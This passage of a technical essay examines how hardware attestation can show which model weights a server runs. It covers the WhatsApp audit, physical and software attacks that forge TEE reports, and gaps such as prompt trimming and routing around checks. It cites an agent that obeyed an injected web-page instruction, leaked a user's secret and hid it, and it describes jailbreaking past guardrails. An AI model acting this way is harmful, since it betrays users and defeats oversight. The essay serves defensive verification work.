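A third design, which WhatsApp uses, puts a measured front end between the user and the model servers. The client checks the front end, which checks the servers. This keeps the client simple, but the user gets no direct evidence about the server that runs the model and has to trust the front end's code.

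That trust can be misplaced. The registry reported in May 2026 that NEAR AI's gateway had no list of approved software for the servers behind it, so it accepted any TDX machine with current firmware. A stricter client called hermes covered part of this gap with its own list. It also checked that the name of the model it received matched the one it had requested, and on 5 May 2026 this check revealed that the service had supplied Qwen3.5-122B instead of DeepSeek-V3.1. The registry does not establish why the swap happened. The name check would not have caught a quantised copy with the same name.

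Resellers add machines to the path. Venice, for example, has to check a customer's account and count usage before passing a request on. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026) argues that the whole path should ideally be attested. This seems stricter than necessary for confirming the model. A reseller that only forwards an encrypted prompt can't read it or give it to a different model, as long as the client has checked the server that holds the key. The reseller can still see who is making requests and when.

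Updates also complicate the check, because while the lab replaces release 3 with release 4, some servers will have the old model hash and others the new one. A client that accepts only EV-2026-118 will reject the updated servers, so the lab needs a record for release 4 before the update starts. The client should also tell the user which record applied.

A signed receipt with each answer would show which model produced it. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a format that combines the model's identity, hashes of the prompt and answer, and attestation details. A receipt arrives after the server has read the prompt, so it can't replace the check made before sending it, but the user could show the receipt to an auditor.

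### What the WhatsApp audit found

WhatsApp's Private Processing service uses language models to summarise messages on confidential servers with AMD processors and H100 GPUs. Meta wanted to keep even its own engineers from reading the messages, and hired Trail of Bits to review the system before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that six consultants spent a total of twelve working weeks on the review and found 28 issues, eight of high severity.

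Each of the eight relates to a step in the client's procedure:

| Step | Fault | Possible consequence | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Reports contained no nonce | An attacker who broke into one server once could impersonate it indefinitely | Reports now include a random value from the client's handshake |
| 2 | The client accepted any AMD chip | An attacker could sign false reports with a key extracted from another chip | Partial: Meta publishes a log of the chips it uses |
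| 3 | The client took the patch level on the firmware's word | Compromised old firmware could pass as up to date | The client checks the level in AMD's certificate |
| 4 | The VM loaded unmeasured settings | Malicious code could run while the report stayed valid | The VM accepts only certain settings and restricts their values |
| 4 | The measurement left out hardware tables | A fake device could read or alter the VM's memory | A measured bootloader checks the tables against an expected hash |
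| 4 | Outsiders couldn't rebuild the server image | A hidden backdoor could go unnoticed | Partial: Meta automated its builds and uses more open code |
| 4 | The client didn't check which transparency log a proof came from | An insider could register malicious software in an unmonitored test log | The client accepts only trusted logs |
| 6 | The VM didn't verify the GPU | A fake GPU could record users' data | The VM verifies the GPU before starting the main service |

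The WhatsApp client tried to reject old firmware, but it took the version number from the attestation report, which the firmware itself writes. Compromised firmware could therefore pass the check by reporting a newer version. AMD also puts a version number in the certificate for the chip's signing key, and compromised firmware can't change that one.

The unmeasured settings and hardware tables are more worrying, because no client could have detected them from the report. The hardware tables list the devices attached to the VM, and the host supplies them at start-up. In both cases the host could change what the VM did while the software measurement still matched the published value. This has to be fixed on the server, whose designers must either measure each input or treat it as hostile. The lab's server would need the same review, because its operator also supplies settings, hardware tables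 and a disk.

Some lower-rated findings matter more for confirming a model's identity than for keeping messages private. When Hess and colleagues altered a file that the server was supposed to verify, the check failed but the main service started anyway. Meta has fixed this. If the lab's server had the same fault, it could detect the wrong weights and still serve them.

Meta's method for hashing model files also left out their names. It hashed each file's contents in alphabetical order of filename, so someone could rename the files to make the server load a different one as the weights without changing the overall hash. A manifest prevents this because it includes the file paths. The report lists this issue as resolved in its summary but as unresolved in its detailed review of the fixes. Meta replied that model files can't run code on the server and that its internal controls make the attack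 harder. That reply answers the privacy concern but doesn't show which file the server used as the model.

The audit also found that transparency proofs never expired, so an insider could bring back an old server image with a known flaw. Proofs for server images now expire after three weeks. An insider could likewise reuse a withdrawn evaluation record if its proof never expires.

Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly before launch. The other eight were of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits concludes that the faults lay in how Meta built and deployed the system, not in the basic idea of a TEE, and expects other teams to make similar mistakes. It thinks negative tests, which deliberately give a system bad inputs, would have caught many of the faults. A developer could start by testing the client with the quantised copy, the replayed report and the withdrawn record,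 and confirm that it does not send a prompt in any of these cases.

### Who offers this evidence today

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined Google's Vertex AI, Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic and OpenAI and found that none offered attested inference through its API. The paper appeared in September 2026 but relies on company documents from 22 May. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published designs. Neither a test nor a design gives ordinary API customers evidence they can check, so Ansari's finding still appears to hold.

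Ansari blames the companies' product decisions rather than missing technology. Google Cloud already rents confidential machines that can attest both the processor and the GPU, so a lab could build the server in the running example there. Google's own model API offers no such evidence, though.

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists Apple, Google and Meta as companies that run confidential AI services for consumers. These services differ in how much a user's device can check. With Google's Private AI Compute, the phone trusts a public key built into its software, and an internal Google system checks the servers' attestation reports. Anderson and colleagues conclude that this protects users well from a rogue employee but not from Google acting as a whole. In November 2025, Google still only planned to let outside experts inspect the evidence.

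WhatsApp's client checks an attestation report, but only from the front end. Meta also records hashes of its model files in a transparency log run by Cloudflare. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), the log also holds hashes of the prompts that Meta gives the model. Meta shares the model files only with reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements, which is close to what a lab with secret weights would need. However, the user's app never compares a model hash with test results.

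Smaller companies offer more direct evidence. Tinfoil, NEAR AI, Phala, Venice and Prem all sell access to models on confidential servers. Phala's *Confidential AI Models* lists only models with public weights. Cohere serves its own models. In September, Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere planned to release the full serving software for auditors to inspect. Cohere's documentation describes the code as open source and reproducible. It lists measurements of the firmware, kernel, inference software and container policy, but doesn't mention a separate hash of the weights.

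The evidence is also often incomplete or unavailable. In the registry's May 2026 results, only one of 22 entries passed overall, and that one lacked a verified back end. Many of the gaps came from timeouts, missing models or data that the registry's program couldn't obtain. These gaps aren't evidence of cheating, but they show how little an outsider could confirm automatically on a given day.

Step 7 is the largest gap. Prem and Cohere describe checks on the hardware, software and connection, and Tinfoil and COCOON add a model hash, but none of them describes comparing a model hash with a signed evaluation record. The lab could adapt existing software for most of the client's procedure, but it would also need an evaluator willing to publish such records and a client that can read them.

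## How far the hardware's signature can be trusted

The client's procedure depends on signatures from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA hardware. Deployment errors like those in the WhatsApp audit can defeat it even when the hardware works correctly. Researchers have also attacked the hardware itself, both by making a genuine chip sign a false report and by extracting a chip's key and using it to sign a false report elsewhere.

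### When the party being checked holds the machine

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a TEE as separating the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. A hospital that rents a confidential VM for patient records relies on this separation to protect the records from a curious administrator or a hacked hypervisor (the host software that runs the VMs). It usually trusts the cloud company's guards and locks to keep strangers away from the server.

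Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's SEV-SNP design assumes the company hosting the hardware won't attack it physically but might attack through the hypervisor it runs. The hospital can tolerate the assumption about physical attacks because a cloud company has little to gain from tampering with its own servers to steal from one customer.

The hardware's signature is much harder to trust as proof of which model a server runs, because the lab profits if users mistake a cheaper copy for the evaluated model. A lab with its own data centres, such as Google, owns the building, employs the technicians and can spend as long as it likes with a server. A lab that rents has no physical access to the cloud provider's machines, but it can buy a similar server and work on that one in private.

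### What researchers have shown

Two attacks disclosed in autumn 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security* summarises the reporting on them. WireTap gave attackers a signing key they could use to forge reports from Intel SGX, the single-process TEE that came before TDX.

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the work to DDR5, the memory in current servers, in *TEE.fail*. They took attestation keys from Intel machines that had every security update and the highest trust status. With such a key they could sign any TDX report they liked. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and so passed the GPU check while running the work with no TEE protection. One of the programs they ran this way was a front end for a language model.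 On AMD, they took only a signing key from a program inside a confidential VM, not the key that AMD's chips use to sign reports.

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026), Shen and Qin used software alone to recover the root secret of an AMD EPYC chip from the Milan generation, the first with SEV-SNP. AMD derives each chip's version-specific signing keys from this secret, so anyone who has it can forge a report that appears to come from fully patched firmware.

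In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) gave a rogue TDX virtual machine the launch measurement of a trusted one, and the processor signed that measurement. The attack worked even in TDX's stronger memory integrity mode. With the right launch measurement, the rogue VM can then fill in the runtime registers itself. DDRop also interferes with protected VMs on AMD servers, but the team forged the report on Intel. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that, according to the team, no earlier attack of this type had broken the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

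Mior, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich made public in November, works similarly against AMD. It lets a malicious VM obtain a valid report that describes a harmless one. XCA's *Mior* (2026) calls the attack software-only, meaning nobody has to open the server. A companion attack, Skyfall, reads data from a protected VM without forging anything. In a test it recovered a disk-encryption key, which in the running example could be the key that decrypts the lab's weights.

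| Attack | Shown on | Access and cost | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX, 3rd-generation Xeon | Physical; under $1,000 and 45 minutes | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | Intel SGX, 3rd-generation Xeon; AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical | Out of scope, according to Intel |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel 5th-generation Xeon; AMD Zen 5 | Physical; under $1,000 and about 15 minutes | Out of scope; no fix planned by AMD, none possible in microcode for Intel |
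| Milan root secret, May 2026 | AMD EPYC 7003 | Control of the host and its firmware | AMD says 2021 firmware blocks the first stage |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | One brief visit; $159 in parts | Both companies had advance notice |
| Mior, November 2026 | AMD EPYC 9135 (Zen 5); Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card | Server makers due to get the firmware fix in December 2026; fixes for embedded chips later |

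Intel's list of processors affected by TEE.fail is longer than the researchers' and covers 4th- and 5th-generation Xeons and Xeon 6. The $159 cost of DDRop excludes labour and development, but the team has published the designs. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that customers must get the BIOS update for Mior from their server's manufacturer, so some machines will probably stay exposed well into 2027.

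### Out of scope

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the physical attacks work. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Asad and colleagues argue that the attacks confirm the vendors were right to leave physical access out of the threat model.

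Critics answer that people buy the technology for the situation the vendors exclude. Chuang and colleagues point out that many services use TEEs specifically so that nobody has to trust the operator, yet server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security. De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who could get the one brief period of physical access their attack needs: technicians, contractors, anyone handling the server in transit, and police with a court order.

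*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, points out that attestation covers what software is running on what kind of chip, but not who has custody of the chip. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential VMs, so anyone can run it on a TDX server in a basement and get a report that looks just like one from Google's data centre.

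I think the vendors' position is coherent but leaves users of this check with little protection in the worst case. If the lab and the host are the same company, the user can't trust it in only one of those roles.

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that requires physical access to exploit. AMD considers the flaw outside its threat model but has fixed it on EPYC 7003 to 9005 processors, and a marker in the attestation report shows whether the platform has the fix. Current firmware also runs a memory check at start-up to guard against one older class of physical attack, and the report shows whether the check finished. A client should require both the fix and the completed memory check.

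Software flaws are easier to handle when the vendor can patch them and the verifier can reject unpatched machines. After an earlier flaw in its microcode loader, for example, AMD released an update that a confidential VM can confirm through its attestation report. The Milan case doesn't fit this pattern. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first stage as a legacy attack that firmware has blocked since 2021. When Shen and Qin reported the second stage, which recovers the secret, AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the second stage depends on the first.

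That reply is unconvincing for anyone who distrusts the machine's owner, because the owner chooses the firmware and can reinstall the old version long enough to recover the secret. Version-specific keys were meant to reveal such a rollback, but they no longer do so on Milan (EPYC 7003) processors. A client can avoid the problem by refusing those processors.

### What one leaked key does to the model hash

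Suppose the lab wants to serve its 8-bit copy and still pass every check against record EV-2026-118. It buys a used Xeon server and obtains the attestation key from its processor, which requires no access to the cloud operator's machines. When a client connects, the lab answers from an ordinary GPU server and signs its own report with that key.

The nine-step procedure gives the client no protection. The lab copies the client's nonce and its own connection key into the report data, so steps 2 and 8 pass. It copies the software measurements from the published build. The public configuration file contains `4be1...c07a`, and the lab writes that file's hash into the false report. For step 6, it forwards evidence from a real confidential GPU elsewhere. The evaluation record is genuine. All the checks pass, so the client sends its prompt, and the 8-bit copy answers it.

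Anyone who holds the hardware's signing key can forge the launch measurement, the runtime registers and the report data, so all three ways of binding the hash fail, as does a salted commitment. The forger can also claim any score for a test run inside a TEE, which is a good reason for the evaluator to witness the test and sign the result separately. The lab is also at risk, because a cloud operator with a leaked signing key could send the lab's key service a false report and receive the key to the weights.

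A valid signature is therefore evidence for h only if the processor's firmware measured the VM correctly, the chip maker has not certified a key that it shouldn't have, and nobody has taken a key from any chip the client accepts. A client that accepts every genuine Intel chip depends on the security of all of them, including the least protected, and not just the one in the lab's server.

How much the signature is worth then depends mostly on who might be cheating:

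| Situation | What a false report would take | Weight of a valid report |
|---|---|---|
| The lab deploys the wrong checkpoint by mistake | Nobody is trying to produce one | High |
| The lab rents, and the client accepts any genuine chip | A vulnerable server that the lab can buy | Low against deliberate fraud |
| The lab rents, and the client accepts only the cloud operator's chips | Help from the cloud operator or someone inside its data centre | Fairly high |
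| The lab owns the data centre | A visit to its own server | Low, unless outsiders control access |

Even where the signature is weak, it makes cheating harder. Today a provider can serve a quantised copy by changing a setting and saying nothing. To forge reports, the provider would have to tamper with the hardware, lie to every client and rely on the silence of several people, any of whom could tell a journalist or a regulator.

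### Knowing where the machine is

In the example, the chip maker's certificate for the stolen key still identifies the chip the key came from, which doesn't belong to the cloud operator. If the operator publishes a signed list of its processors, a client can detect the false report by checking whether that chip is on the list.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether evidence came from a registered Intel, AMD or Arm processor. The organisation signs a certificate for each chip's identifier, and the verifier compares it with the identifier in the evidence. This comparison added about 5 milliseconds to checking a TDX quote. Someone other than the lab must sign the certificates, because the lab could otherwise certify the server in its office.

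When the Ritual employee compared cloud companies, Microsoft and Amazon signed statements that a VM was running in their clouds. Google had no such statement for TDX or SEV-SNP VMs, although work on one was reportedly under way, but its managed container service does issue them. AMD's VLEK, the signing key it issues to cloud operators, also ties a report to one company. Intel's equivalent, Platform Ownership Endorsements, had not shipped when the essay appeared, but by September 2026 Sakurai listed it as part of Intel's attestation software.

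A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to an encrypted connection, and SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that none stopped an attacker from relaying a user to a compromised machine. Sakurai argues that an attacker needs a private key from inside the TEE to defeat the better designs, and that getting one would normally take a physical attack. If so, a list of machines in well-guarded locations helps here too, though not against a software attack like Skyfall on an unpatched machine inside the data centre.

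Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. This is the case that matters for a lab that serves its model from its own data centre. A user who doubts the lab would learn nothing new from its signed list, so someone outside the lab has to inspect the building.

Proof of Cloud, an alliance of several organisations, tries to provide this. Its members witness where a particular chip is and, if a majority votes for it, add the chip to a shared registry. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, only the level that relies on human witnesses was operating, and witnessing every processor by hand doesn't scale. Someone could also fit a DDRop device within minutes of an inspection, so inspectors would need seals, cameras or their own guards between visits. That is expensive for a company with thousands of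 servers, but a lab could set aside a small, sealed group of machines for the model covered by a particular record.

### Revocation, second vendors and better memory

Chip makers can revoke the certificate of a chip whose key has leaked, and clients that check for revocation will then reject it. But leaks are hard to detect, because a forged report looks like any other and a lab that extracted a key for its own use has no reason to announce it. Revocation works best after a researcher publishes a key or a thief uses one carelessly. Sakurai points out that an organisation can withdraw its own certificate for a machine faster than it can get the chip maker to act. On Intel servers, a factory reset also gives the machine a new identity, which invalidates old ownership endorsements.

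Requiring reports from two vendors' hardware adds less assurance than it seems to. The GPU's report already comes from a second company, but it contains no model hash, and Chuang and colleagues were able to use a borrowed one. A lab could run the model on an Intel server and an AMD server and provide both reports, but only one server generates the answer. The user would have to send each prompt to both and compare the answers, which can differ slightly even when both servers run the same model.

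The idea suits evaluations better, because a test happens once. Schnabl and colleagues proposed it for audits. But a lab that owned all the machines could still cheat, because attackers can now use published methods to forge attestation reports on both Intel and AMD hardware.

Better memory protection would deal with the cause. The SGX in older PCs had stronger memory encryption, but it covered only 512 MB. To protect up to a terabyte, the server versions gave up the guarantee that memory holds the latest value written to it, and they always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Vendors have since added further protections, but attacks still succeed against them. TEE.fail and Mior both worked with AMD's ciphertext hiding turned on, and DDRop forged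 a measurement despite Intel's stronger integrity mode.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel will drop SGX in favour of TDX. TEE.fail took its key from the SGX program that certifies TDX quotes, so that key should be harder to reach if a separate security engine holds it instead. DDRop would probably still work after the change, since it alters the measurement before it is signed.

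For the lab's rented server, the sensible combination today is a signed list of chips from the cloud operator, a client that refuses Milan chips and unpatched firmware, and a revocation check on every connection. None of this needs new hardware. A lab that owns its data centre also needs outside inspectors.

### The argument over AI governance

People who want to use TEEs to enforce rules on AI companies, or treaties between states, disagree about how much these same weaknesses matter. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) is fairly optimistic. Gloria Z wrote it during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, and it doesn't necessarily reflect the institute's views.

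Part of the case for confidential VMs is that they already exist. Companies pay for them to protect users' privacy, so a regulator could build on commercial products instead of waiting for new chips. The alternative, a zero-knowledge proof, slows the model by several orders of magnitude. A server that proves what software it runs could also enforce safety rules without anyone reading users' conversations, which Gloria Z sees as the way to avoid mass surveillance in the name of safety.

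If the party under inspection is a state, the study considers physical attacks within scope, and Gloria Z calls key extraction "relatively low-hanging fruit" in that case. Anyone who controls a chip maker's root keys could certify a false key without having a chip. Outsiders can't inspect how the chips are designed or made, which the study treats as the biggest problem. It concludes that the security issues are "numerous and fixable", but that today's hardware is unacceptably vulnerable for this purpose.

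A treaty also has to account for machines that send no reports. In Gloria Z's rough example, an operator hides 100 of a data centre's 10,000 GPUs. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the hidden GPUs would together pass 10²⁴ operations, a limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 100 days. This objection doesn't apply to the narrower check described here, which concerns only the server answering the user.

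Sceptics doubt that trust moves away from the operator. A reader of the Ritual employee's essay asked whether it amounted to admitting that TEEs don't work and that everyone should trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that current TEEs fail when an attacker has physical access to the machine, and that big data centres prevent such access, but accepted that this doesn't help against a government with power over the cloud company. The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google and thinks it is a mistake to try to remove the host from the trust boundary. Glaze sees the purpose as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive".

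Much of this disagreement is about who the adversary is. Glaze's standard is reasonable for a company that might cut corners, because its customers and employees could expose it, but the standard fails for a state that wants to train a forbidden model and can order its technicians to keep quiet. The check on the lab's 70-billion-parameter model is closer to the first case, so I would use it now, along with the cloud operator's list of chips, but I would not yet base a treaty on it.

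"Fixable" also needs a qualification, because the memory weakness can't be repaired in existing processors. Gloria Z groups physical attacks with the problems that engineers can solve by repairing one flaw after another, which works for firmware. Fixing the memory weakness requires new chips, and servers bought this year will probably still be in use when those arrive. The open chip designs that the study hopes for are further off. One project to build a signing chip that regenerates its key from tiny variations in the silicon, instead of storing it, is a four-year programme.

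## What a successful check shows about the answers a user gets

If the hardware is sound, the client works correctly and all nine steps pass, the user can conclude that the connected server started the published software, and that this software loaded weights with hash `4be1...c07a`. The evaluator tested weights with the same hash and received harmful help on 12 of 400 prompts.

Users will probably also want to conclude, for example, that the tested model wrote the answer on their screen and that the answer is as safe as the record suggests. Whether those conclusions hold depends on what the software does between receiving a prompt and returning an answer, and on how closely the evaluator's test resembled normal use.

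| What a user might believe | Does the check show it? | How it could be false | Extra measurement that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server loaded the evaluated weights | Yes | – | – |
| The system prompt, sampling defaults and precision match the record | Yes, for the fixed settings | The software adds text to the prompt for each user | A signed hash of the full input |
| No adapter alters the weights | Only if the software can't load one unrecorded | The operator adds one by remote command | A log entry for every load |
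| The model read all of the user's text | No | The server drops part of a long document | Signed hashes of the text before and after trimming |
| The model has the same tools and documents as in the test | No | The lab adds web search after the test | Tool versions in the configuration hash, and hashes of what the tools return |
| A safety classifier screened the answer | Only if the measured software runs it | The classifier runs on another company's server | The classifier's own model hash and its signed verdict |
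| The evaluated model wrote the answer | Only if the software can't call another model | A busy server forwards the prompt to a smaller model outside the TEE | Measured network rules and a signature on each answer |
| The weights haven't changed since loading | No | An attacker takes over the VM and overwrites them | Repeated hashing by code the attacker can't alter |
| The lab's other servers run the same model | No | Only clients that ask for evidence reach an attested server | Signed answers from every server |
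| The test results apply to this use | No | The evaluator tested without tools, and the product has them | None; this needs new tests |

### What surrounds the weights

The client in the running example compares the configuration hash with the record, so it would detect a change to the lab's standard system prompt. But a chat service may assemble a new prompt for every request from the standard text, the date, the user's saved details and earlier messages. A hash of a start-up file can cover only the part that stays the same. Another company that builds a product on the lab's server may also add its own instructions or override the sampling defaults, and the product's users have no evidence about either.

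When a conversation exceeds the model's context limit, the server has to drop some of the text, such as the beginning of a contract that the user pasted in. Bicakci considers a similar threat in grant evaluation, where the model receives a proposal with the damaging passages removed. The design records a hash of the file the applicant submitted and another of the cleaned-up text. The cleaning happens outside the TEE, so an auditor has to repeat it to confirm that the cleaned-up text came from the submitted file. A chat server could trim the conversation inside the TEE and sign hashes of the full and trimmed versions.

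Tools give the model text that nobody had seen when the evaluator ran the test. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, demonstrate this with an agent running in a confidential VM. A user told the agent a secret, asked it not to pass the secret on, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The page the agent fetched contained an instruction to send the secret to a web address and not mention doing so. The agent followed the instruction and gave the user only the opening hours, and a matching model hash would not have prevented this.

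The CORDE system lets a user's data leave the VM only after the software records what it is about to send, to whom and why. The user can read this log later. On a benchmark of agents that make frequent outside calls, the logging added 0.44% to the time per task.

A confidential VM can open network connections, so a busy server could forward prompts to a smaller model in an ordinary data centre. Encrypting the prompt for the checked server doesn't prevent this, because that server can decrypt it and send it on. With a log like CORDE's, which Shiina and colleagues designed for privacy, the user would find an entry naming the recipient, but no proof of which model the recipient ran. The lab could instead block all outgoing connections in the measured software, which is simpler but rules out web search.

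### A guardrail that runs without making the agent safe

Operators often rely on a safety classifier or another guardrail to catch the model's mistakes. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves to users that a particular open-source guardrail ran before they received an answer. A public wrapper program containing the guardrail starts in an AWS Nitro Enclave, which measures the program. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, and the wrapper passes the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail.

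The proof worked in the team's tests. Verification failed in all ten trials in which they changed a line of the guardrail's code, all 100 in which they changed a byte of the attestation, and all 100 in which they changed the answer.

The guardrail was much less reliable. One of the two tested, Llama Guard 3, classifies text as safe or unsafe. On a public set of toxic and harmless chat messages, it caught only 54% of the unsafe ones, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. A user could therefore hold a valid proof for an answer that the guardrail had wrongly let through. A dishonest developer could also study the open-source guardrail, find a jailbreak that gets past it and still show users a valid proof. Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety.

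In these experiments, the wrapper called both the agent's main model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard 3 through other companies' interfaces, so neither model ran inside the enclave. The enclave's measurement shows which interfaces the wrapper was written to call, but it would not have changed if one of those companies had replaced the model behind its interface.

The lab in the running example can avoid this last problem by running its classifier inside the confidential VM and checking it against its own model hash. To account for the classifier's mistakes, the evaluator would have to test the model and the classifier together and put both hashes in the record. Jin and colleagues present it as an advantage that developers can adopt an established guardrail without a new audit of the whole system, but users then have no measurement of how well the guardrail works with this model.

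### Changes after loading

An attacker who takes over the VM can overwrite the weights in GPU memory without changing any measurement, but the published software may also allow such changes. Some inference engines can load an adapter or replace the weights while the server is running, to switch between fine-tuned models or for training. If the lab leaves this feature on and its staff can use it remotely, the lab can change the model after the client's check without breaking into anything. As with Phala's development image, the mistake is accepting that build. Whoever draws up the client's list of accepted builds should look for remote logins, administrative commands and anything else that can write to the model's memory.

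Jin and colleagues face the same problem with the private agent, which loads after the measurement. If the agent could run commands inside the enclave, it might switch the guardrail off. They suggest limiting the agent to prompts and other non-executable material. The lab could apply the same rule to anything its server accepts after starting.

Hashing the weights in GPU memory every hour would catch accidental changes, but an attacker who controls the VM also controls the hashing program. Restarting the server every day uses fewer resources and removes any altered weights, because the software reloads the model from the verified disk. The attacker could still return through the same security flaw.

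### Signing each answer

The client's procedure ends when it sends the prompt, so it leaves no evidence about the answer. A server can add this, as in the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, by signing the model hash, the input and the output together. For the lab's server, the report data for one answer could be:

```
report data = SHA-512(h || configuration hash || random number
                        || hash of full input || hash of answer)
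```

The full input is everything the engine gives the model, including the system prompt, earlier messages and retrieved documents. If the lab keeps its system prompt secret, the server should hash that part separately so that the user can still check the rest. It should also salt the hash of a short prompt to stop people from finding the prompt by hashing guesses.

This closes several of the gaps. A reseller can't alter the answer on its way to the user without invalidating the signature. A user can confirm that the server passed on the whole document. If the published software signs only what its own engine produces, it won't sign an answer from a fallback model outside the TEE. An auditor can later ask for the retrieved documents and compare them with their hashes, though a matching hash doesn't show that a web page is accurate or harmless.

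An agent may call the model dozens of times before it answers. The server has to sign each call or a list of all of them, because a signature on only the final call would not cover the agent's earlier decisions.

Hardware signatures add little overhead to a chat service. In Jin and colleagues' tests, producing a signature took 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. Duddu and He reduce the overhead further by handling queries in batches. Many services send an answer piece by piece, so a signature over the whole answer arrives after the user has read most of it.

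If the server computes the hash h only at startup and reuses it in every statement, signing each answer doesn't show that the weights are still unchanged. Signing also doesn't ensure that an answer is good. Bicakci gives the example of grant scoring, where attestation can show that the approved model scored an unaltered proposal using the approved rubric, but not that the score was fair.

### One server and the rest of the fleet

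Checking one server shows nothing about the lab's other servers. The lab might run attested servers in one region and unattested ones in another, or use a compressed model for its free app. Its own staff might use the same weights without safety classifiers, or a newer model that no outsider has tested.

A user's conversation can move between servers. In Shiina and colleagues' design, the service stores an encrypted history so that another server can continue the work while the user is offline. They point out that checking only the original server is not enough. In CORDE, a separate attested service holds the key to the history and gives it only to servers running the expected software. For the lab's servers, it should also require the expected model hash.

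A regulator can't learn what the whole public receives by connecting a few hundred times and counting how often the check passes. Requesting evidence identifies a client as one that checks, so a dishonest operator could use a load balancer to send every such client to the attested servers and everyone else to a cheaper model. Clients that check would still get the evaluated model, but the regulator would overestimate how many users do.

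If every server signed every answer, whether or not the client asked, ordinary users' apps could pass a sample of signatures to an auditor. The auditor could also compare the number of signatures with the number of answers billed. If the lab billed for ten million answers in a month but could produce signatures for only nine million, there would be no evidence that the evaluated model produced the other million. This comparison would cover paid public use, but internal use may not appear in any billing record.

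### Why the same weights can give different answers

Two servers with the same weights, settings and prompt can still produce different text. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A language model does billions of such additions for every token, and a different GPU or number of GPUs can change their order.

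The order of the additions can also change on a single machine, because a busy service processes several users' prompts together as a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a GPU gives exactly the same result when it repeats one matrix multiplication a thousand times, but sending one prompt to a standard vLLM server 1,000 times produced 80 different answers. With code that keeps the order fixed for any batch size, the answer was the same every time.

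Most of these tiny differences have no visible effect. But when two possible next tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference may change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards can differ. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found this pattern in thousands of answers from OpenAI's API with fixed random seeds. The answers diverged rarely, and at only a few token positions.

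Such a difference has more chances to grow in a long answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect on test scores by running the same weights with different GPUs and batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, for two models on four GPUs. BF16 and FP16 both store a number in 16 bits, but FP16 keeps more digits.

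| Test | Reasoning model, BF16 | Reasoning model, FP16 | Ordinary model, BF16 | Ordinary model, FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24, an exam with 30 maths questions | 8.39 | 6.94 | 1.92 | 0 |
| MATH500, a set of 500 maths questions | 1.41 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy programming tasks | 3.22 | 1.26 | 1.14 | 0.84 |

The reasoning model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes out long working before it answers, and the ordinary one is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The AIME figures look alarming partly because the exam is so short that one question is worth 3.3 points. The MATH500 figures are a better guide for the lab's record, which has 400 prompts. If its failure rate moved by one point, from 3.0% to 2.0% or 4.0%, it would still be inside the record's interval of 1.7% to 5.2%. The numerical differences therefore wouldn't change a careful reader's view of the model, though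 they could affect whether it passes a customer's 2% limit.

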